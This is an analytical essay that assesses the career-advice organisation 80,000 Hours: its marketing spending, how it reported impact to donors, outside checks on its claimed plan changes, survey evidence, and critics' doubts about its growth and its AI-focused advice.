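80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2024), an advertisement for a new head of marketing with a budget of $3 million a year, reported that the hours people spent with 80,000 Hours' content had increased 6.5-fold since the marketing programme began. The organisation's later figures are hard to reconcile with this. Total engagement hours rose by 30% between 2022 and 2024, and time spent on the website and podcast combined less than doubled between 2021 and 2024. The later figures exclude most of the time that came from paid marketing, so the 6.5-fold figure probably includes time spent watching advertisements and sponsored videos, which is a much weaker kind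 of engagement than reading an article.

In the second quarter of 2025, 80,000 Hours analysed the impact of its marketing. It had spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over the previous two and a half years. The results had generally met or exceeded its expectations, but it concluded that its advertisements were "not attracting particularly promising users as cost effectively as we would like". It decided to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and to put more effort into content that people find without paid promotion, starting with video. It continued to give away free books, because the analysis gave it no reason to stop.

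80,000 Hours has published that conclusion but not the analysis behind it. Outsiders do not know how it defined a promising user, how many the advertisements attracted or what each one cost. The conclusion fits the evidence from 2022, when the new visitors already seemed less interested than the old ones. The cut came only months after Open Philanthropy's marketing grant of February 2025. According to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)*, that grant was meant to expand the reach of the website, newsletter and advice service. At the reduced rate of spending, the grant's $2.7 million would cover almost three years of marketing.

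The move to video began well. 80,000 Hours calculated that its first two long videos about AI risk cost $0.11 and $0.39 per engagement hour, including staff time, far less than the $45 that an extra hour on its website cost in 2022. But an hour of watching YouTube may lead to fewer career changes than an hour of reading career advice. 80,000 Hours has raised a similar doubt about its podcast's new YouTube audience.

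The retreat was short or incomplete. By May 2026 the marketing team was again spending around $2 million a year, including on digital advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, and hoped to expand quickly, according to 80,000 Hours' *[Closed] Open position* (2026). The job advertisement does not explain why paid marketing had become attractive again. The role includes checking whether the results that advertising platforms report match what people go on to do.

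## What did 80,000 Hours tell its donors, and how strong was the evidence?

Clicks, calls and subscribers matter to 80,000 Hours' donors only if some of them lead to better careers. Evidence about careers takes years to collect, and 80,000 Hours shared it with its largest donors first.

80,000 Hours (2020) prepared its 2019 review in November 2019 but held it back until some of those donors had replied, so that it could tell other supporters its funding situation before asking them for money. It did much the same the next year, sending a private review to a couple of its biggest donors in November 2020. The public version, Todd's (2021) *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, followed in May 2021. It omitted confidential information and added some context, but kept most of the substance.

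| Period reviewed | Prepared | Public release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | November 2019 | April 2020 | 109 pages |
| 2020 | November 2020 | May 2021 | 42 pages plus appendices |
| 2021 and 2022 | Not stated | March 2023 | 14 pages plus appendices |

80,000 Hours published no review of 2021 alone. Brenton Mayer, who ran impact evaluation until late 2022, said in the discussion of the organisation's two-year review that combining the years had saved hundreds of hours of staff time. Staff had written only a "mini" review for internal use in 2021, when 80,000 Hours did not fundraise. Mayer regretted not announcing the decision.

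Outsiders judging 80,000 Hours in May or June 2022 therefore had to rely on a review written 18 months earlier, before nearly all of the hiring. They could not see the budgeting errors behind the general support grant, or how many careers 80,000 Hours had changed since 2020. Open Philanthropy had more information, because it had run its own survey, had almost certainly read the private review, and could ask for more. Neither organisation has published what 80,000 Hours sent with its 2022 requests.

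80,000 Hours later reported even less publicly. It considered publishing nothing about 2023 to mid-2025, because it was not fundraising, and then settled on a "minimal version" without opinions or plans. It warned that brevity had made the review "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", since problems are harder to explain briefly. The 2019 review, by contrast, had included a list of arguments against funding 80,000 Hours. Mayer thought that donors either give these analyses little weight or prefer to study the source material themselves. That suits an organisation with one dominant donor, because the donor can get the source material, but it suits the public less well.

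### Open Philanthropy's check on the 2018 evaluation

In its 2018 evaluation, 80,000 Hours scored plan changes on a scale that rose by factors of ten. According to *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, donors and researchers typically valued getting someone into a position rated 100 one to three years sooner at over $1 million in extra donations. Because a few cases made up so much of the total value, misjudging a handful of people could change the overall result.

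Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top plan changes for more detail about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described its role as much smaller than the evaluation had. Cotra estimated that, for the changes it tracked, 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact by a factor of two.

80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found out about in 2019. When it reviewed its cases, five changes it had rated at 100 or more did not meet the new standard. It had been too ready to believe it had redirected someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism. The community often helps such people change careers without 80,000 Hours. If someone had a 50% chance of making the same move through friends, 80,000 Hours can claim only half the credit.

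It had also overvalued "speed-ups", in which someone makes a change sooner than they otherwise would have. A person who enters a field two years early gives up the skills and contacts they would have built elsewhere in that time, and the evaluation had not properly subtracted the value of these.

Cotra's interviews are the best public evidence that Open Philanthropy tested 80,000 Hours' claims independently. Open Philanthropy still awarded 80,000 Hours about $3.5 million in February 2020, so it evidently thought half the claimed impact was enough to justify the grant.

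### Two new measures and the case for growth

In 2019, 80,000 Hours devoted the equivalent of about one full-time employee to building two replacement measures. "Top plan changes" are the few cases that it thinks account for most of the value, and staff investigate each in depth. "Criteria-based plan changes" cover more people with a simpler test. In the 2022 version, a person counts if they took a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. The count is easy to misread because it can include changes that would probably have happened anyway. If 100 changes each just met the threshold, 80,000 Hours would have caused only about 30 of them.

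In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours counted 188 criteria-based plan changes and a net 11 new top plan changes, after adding 12 and removing an old one that no longer met the criteria. Todd lowered the estimate of plan changes per FTE for 2018 and 2019 by 20%, though the estimate for 2016 and 2017 went up. 80,000 Hours thought it had produced fewer plan changes in each of 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. Its leading explanation was that rapid audience growth from 2015 to 2017 had let it reach many easily persuaded people for the first time, which it could do only once.

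Todd argued for growth anyway. The review assumed that plan changes per FTE would stay near the 2018–2019 level or fall moderately, so the total would grow about as fast as the staff or slightly slower. Todd thought expansion was well worth it at that rate, and was more confident of this than he had been two years earlier, partly because the evaluation had improved. The assumption about new staff is the weak point, because 80,000 Hours had just been through a period in which its budget rose and its results fell. If the easily persuaded readers had run out, the next hires would probably achieve less than the existing team.

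The same analysis estimated what each programme produced in "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years" per FTE. This unit is roughly a year of work at the height of someone's career, adjusted for how much good the job does and how far in the future the work is. The website came first with 6.5, followed by the podcast (4.1), advising (3.8), the job board (2.9) and headhunting (2.5). 80,000 Hours warned that the figures were not robust, but it paused headhunting soon afterwards, in line with them.

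### What the two-year review added

The review of 2021 and 2022 offered much weaker evidence about careers. 80,000 Hours had last analysed top plan changes in 2020, so it had no new count of the cases it thought mattered most. Mayer wrote that staff had made a "scrappy internal update" to the 2020 cost-effectiveness estimates, which they did not publish. They thought cost-effectiveness per full-time-equivalent staff member had fallen, but were not sure by how much.

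The main new evidence was a 2022 user survey, in which 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff identified 266 of these cases as criteria-based plan changes.

| How impressive staff found the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Most impressive | 19 | 7% |
| Moderately impressive | 69 | 26% |
| The rest | 178 | 67% |
| Total | 266 | 100% |

If all 266 only just passed the 30% test, they would amount to about 80 changes that 80,000 Hours caused. The true figure is probably higher, because some people will have been far above the threshold. The 266 may not be comparable with the 188 from 2020, because the two counts may cover different periods and 80,000 Hours may have searched harder for one than the other. The 266 are also weak evidence about the people hired in 2022, because career changes take so long to show up.

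In 2022, 80,000 Hours promoted the survey in its newsletter and podcast, on social media and through paid advertisements. It also emailed everyone it had advised, people whose plan changes it had already recorded, and people who had told staff that 80,000 Hours helped them get a job. Programme leads sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. Such targeted outreach is a good way to find success stories, but it cannot show what share of users benefit. The survey also had technical faults, including a coding error that hid 14 key questions from many respondents.

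Another problem is that 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours. Many of them will have had other routes into the same jobs, and 80,000 Hours had learned from its 2019 investigation that it was most likely to claim too much credit for people like these. I trust the survey as evidence that 80,000 Hours matters to many careers, but not as a measure of how much it matters to them.

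Mayer also acknowledged the limits of the in-depth method. It took hundreds of hours, its results lagged by years, and the same person could rate the same case differently on another day. Most cases came from interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, whom interviewees may have wanted to please, and the case studies could not be shared publicly. But the method captured only a small fraction of 80,000 Hours' impact, so the published counts could be too low even if the credit claimed for each case was too high.

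### Open Philanthropy's own survey

Open Philanthropy had evidence that did not depend on 80,000 Hours finding its own success stories. Between September and November 2020, it surveyed 217 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. It chose mainly people whose careers it expected to do an unusual amount of good. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* listed 80,000 Hours among the seven influences that did best across several measures. The others were the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

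The survey began with an open question about what had most increased each person's expected impact. Open Philanthropy later showed respondents a list of 34 organisations, works and discussion groups and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. It weighted the answers by its own rough estimate of how valuable each person's career was. In the weighted results, 80,000 Hours tied for first in mentions across the open answers, came fourth when people picked their top four factors, and came second when they rated the list. These ranks may slightly understate its influence, because when someone named its coaching as a top factor, Open Philanthropy usually gave half the credit to the coach personally.

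This is stronger evidence than the user survey, but it has gaps that matter for the 2022 grants:

- Most of the effects dated from 2015 to 2018, when 80,000 Hours was much smaller.
- Open Philanthropy did not adjust the rankings for an organisation's size or cost, so a high rank does not mean good value.
- People whom 80,000 Hours had put off altogether were unlikely to be in the sample.
- Respondents were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which had funded many of the organisations they were rating.

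Open Philanthropy later told 80,000 Hours that from 2020 to 2022 it had helped a similar proportion of respondents and probably a larger number of people. This is mildly encouraging, but 80,000 Hours' costs doubled over the same period.

A broader survey gives some idea of the harm that Open Philanthropy's sample would miss. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 37.1% of respondents named the 80,000 Hours website among the largest influences on their ability to do good, just behind personal contacts. But 9.6% named 80,000 Hours as a negative influence on their involvement in effective altruism, and again only personal contacts were named more often. Rethink Priorities thought this was probably because more people had come across these two than the other influences.

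### Diminishing returns and a larger budget

In its March 2023 review, 80,000 Hours guessed that it had "continued to see diminishing returns to its impact per staff member per year". The review also included plans to hire 12 more people and raise the baseline budget, excluding marketing, from $8.8 million in 2023 to $13.7 million in 2024.

80,000 Hours gave different figures in the copy it posted for the effective altruism community. There it planned to add 11 people and first listed budgets of $12 million and $17 million, which it cut three weeks later to $10 million and $15.5 million. It called these "expansion" budgets, so they were probably what it would have spent if donors had been generous. It grew more slowly than that, spending $10.4 million in 2024, which was about a quarter below even the baseline, whether or not that total includes marketing.

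Readers challenged the strategy in December 2023, when 80,000 Hours asked the public for $1.2 million. This was the last 20% of its general budget for nine months, and Open Philanthropy had already covered the rest. One reader pointed out that staff numbers had risen by about 35% that year, while job board clicks were the only key measure that had changed much. Another quoted the passage on diminishing returns and asked why 80,000 Hours thought hiring more people was the best way to increase its impact.

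80,000 Hours replied that returns can diminish while total impact still grows significantly. The logic is sound, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 people, who each cost $250,000 a year to employ, produce 100 plan changes a year. A plan change then costs $50,000. If hiring ten more people raises the total to 130, the extra changes cost about $83,000 each, and the hiring is still worthwhile for a donor who values a plan change at $200,000. If the ten add only five changes, each extra change costs $500,000, and the same donor should not fund the hiring.

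In the first case, the average per person falls by only 13%, from 5 to 4.3, although the new staff are 40% less productive than existing staff. A small fall in the average can therefore occur even when new hires are much less productive, and 80,000 Hours published neither the change in its average nor the figure for new hires. It said further investment was "well above" the usual bar for cost-effectiveness. When a reader asked for evidence, it answered that much of its data contained personal details or came from analyses it could not share.

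80,000 Hours had better answers about the measures themselves. Some of the new staff worked on internal systems, and better advice could do more good without attracting more readers. The advising team had lost a manager and put more effort into headhunting and the quality of its calls. The job board's results are harder to explain, because its clicks rose by 81% in 2023, far more than any other programme's main measure, in a year when 80,000 Hours had reduced its staffing.

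### Is influence the same as benefit?

80,000 Hours' general case can hold even if its counts are far off. In 2023 it told donors that it had tracked 604 plan changes by the end of 2022, and that an average one was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the world. At $200,000 each, they would be worth about $121 million. If 80,000 Hours was again claiming twice the credit it deserved, the total would be about $60 million, still more than the £30.9 million it had received from all donors by May 2024. However, the calculation assumes that 80,000 Hours is sending people to the right problems, which its strongest critics dispute.

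*EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (Tan, 2024) surveyed funding for organisations that support effective altruism, on behalf of a group of donors. It recorded a concern that 80,000 Hours had spent enormous sums without a clear positive impact. In the discussion that followed, one of the report's interviewees, who had been among 80,000 Hours' largest donors from 2014 to 2018, accepted that the organisation had great influence but denied that this proved any benefit. The former donor gave two imaginary examples of how this influence could go wrong. In the first, a woman stops planning to donate because 80,000 Hours says her career matters more, and then cannot get any of the jobs it recommends. In the second, a man leaves valuable work that suits him for an AI job where he cannot say what good he does.

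The former donor also reported that some people who do put AI first worry that 80,000 Hours may have led more people than any other organisation in the movement into jobs that make AI more powerful. On that view, some of its plan changes should count as negative. Tan made the related point that the measure of peak years depends heavily on how much value 80,000 Hours assigns to each problem. A donor sceptical about work on AI could agree with 80,000 Hours about every individual career and still put the total near zero or below it.

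Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours thought several of these disagreements were reasonable and worried in particular about the organization's advice on working at AI companies. Koehler had asked for views on 80,000 Hours' influence before, in *Request for input* (2022), where David Reinstein objected that the organization had pushed aside non-longtermist causes.

Survey data weakens that objection, although it covers people's priorities rather than the jobs they take, which were the former donor's complaint. In the 2022 EA Survey, 28.6% of people who had found effective altruism through 80,000 Hours gave global poverty the highest priority rating, almost the same share as among all respondents. For animal welfare, the shares were 9.6% in this group and 11.8% overall. Because 80,000 Hours recruits so many people, it was the second-largest source of people who gave poverty the highest rating, which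 even a donor with no interest in AI could value.
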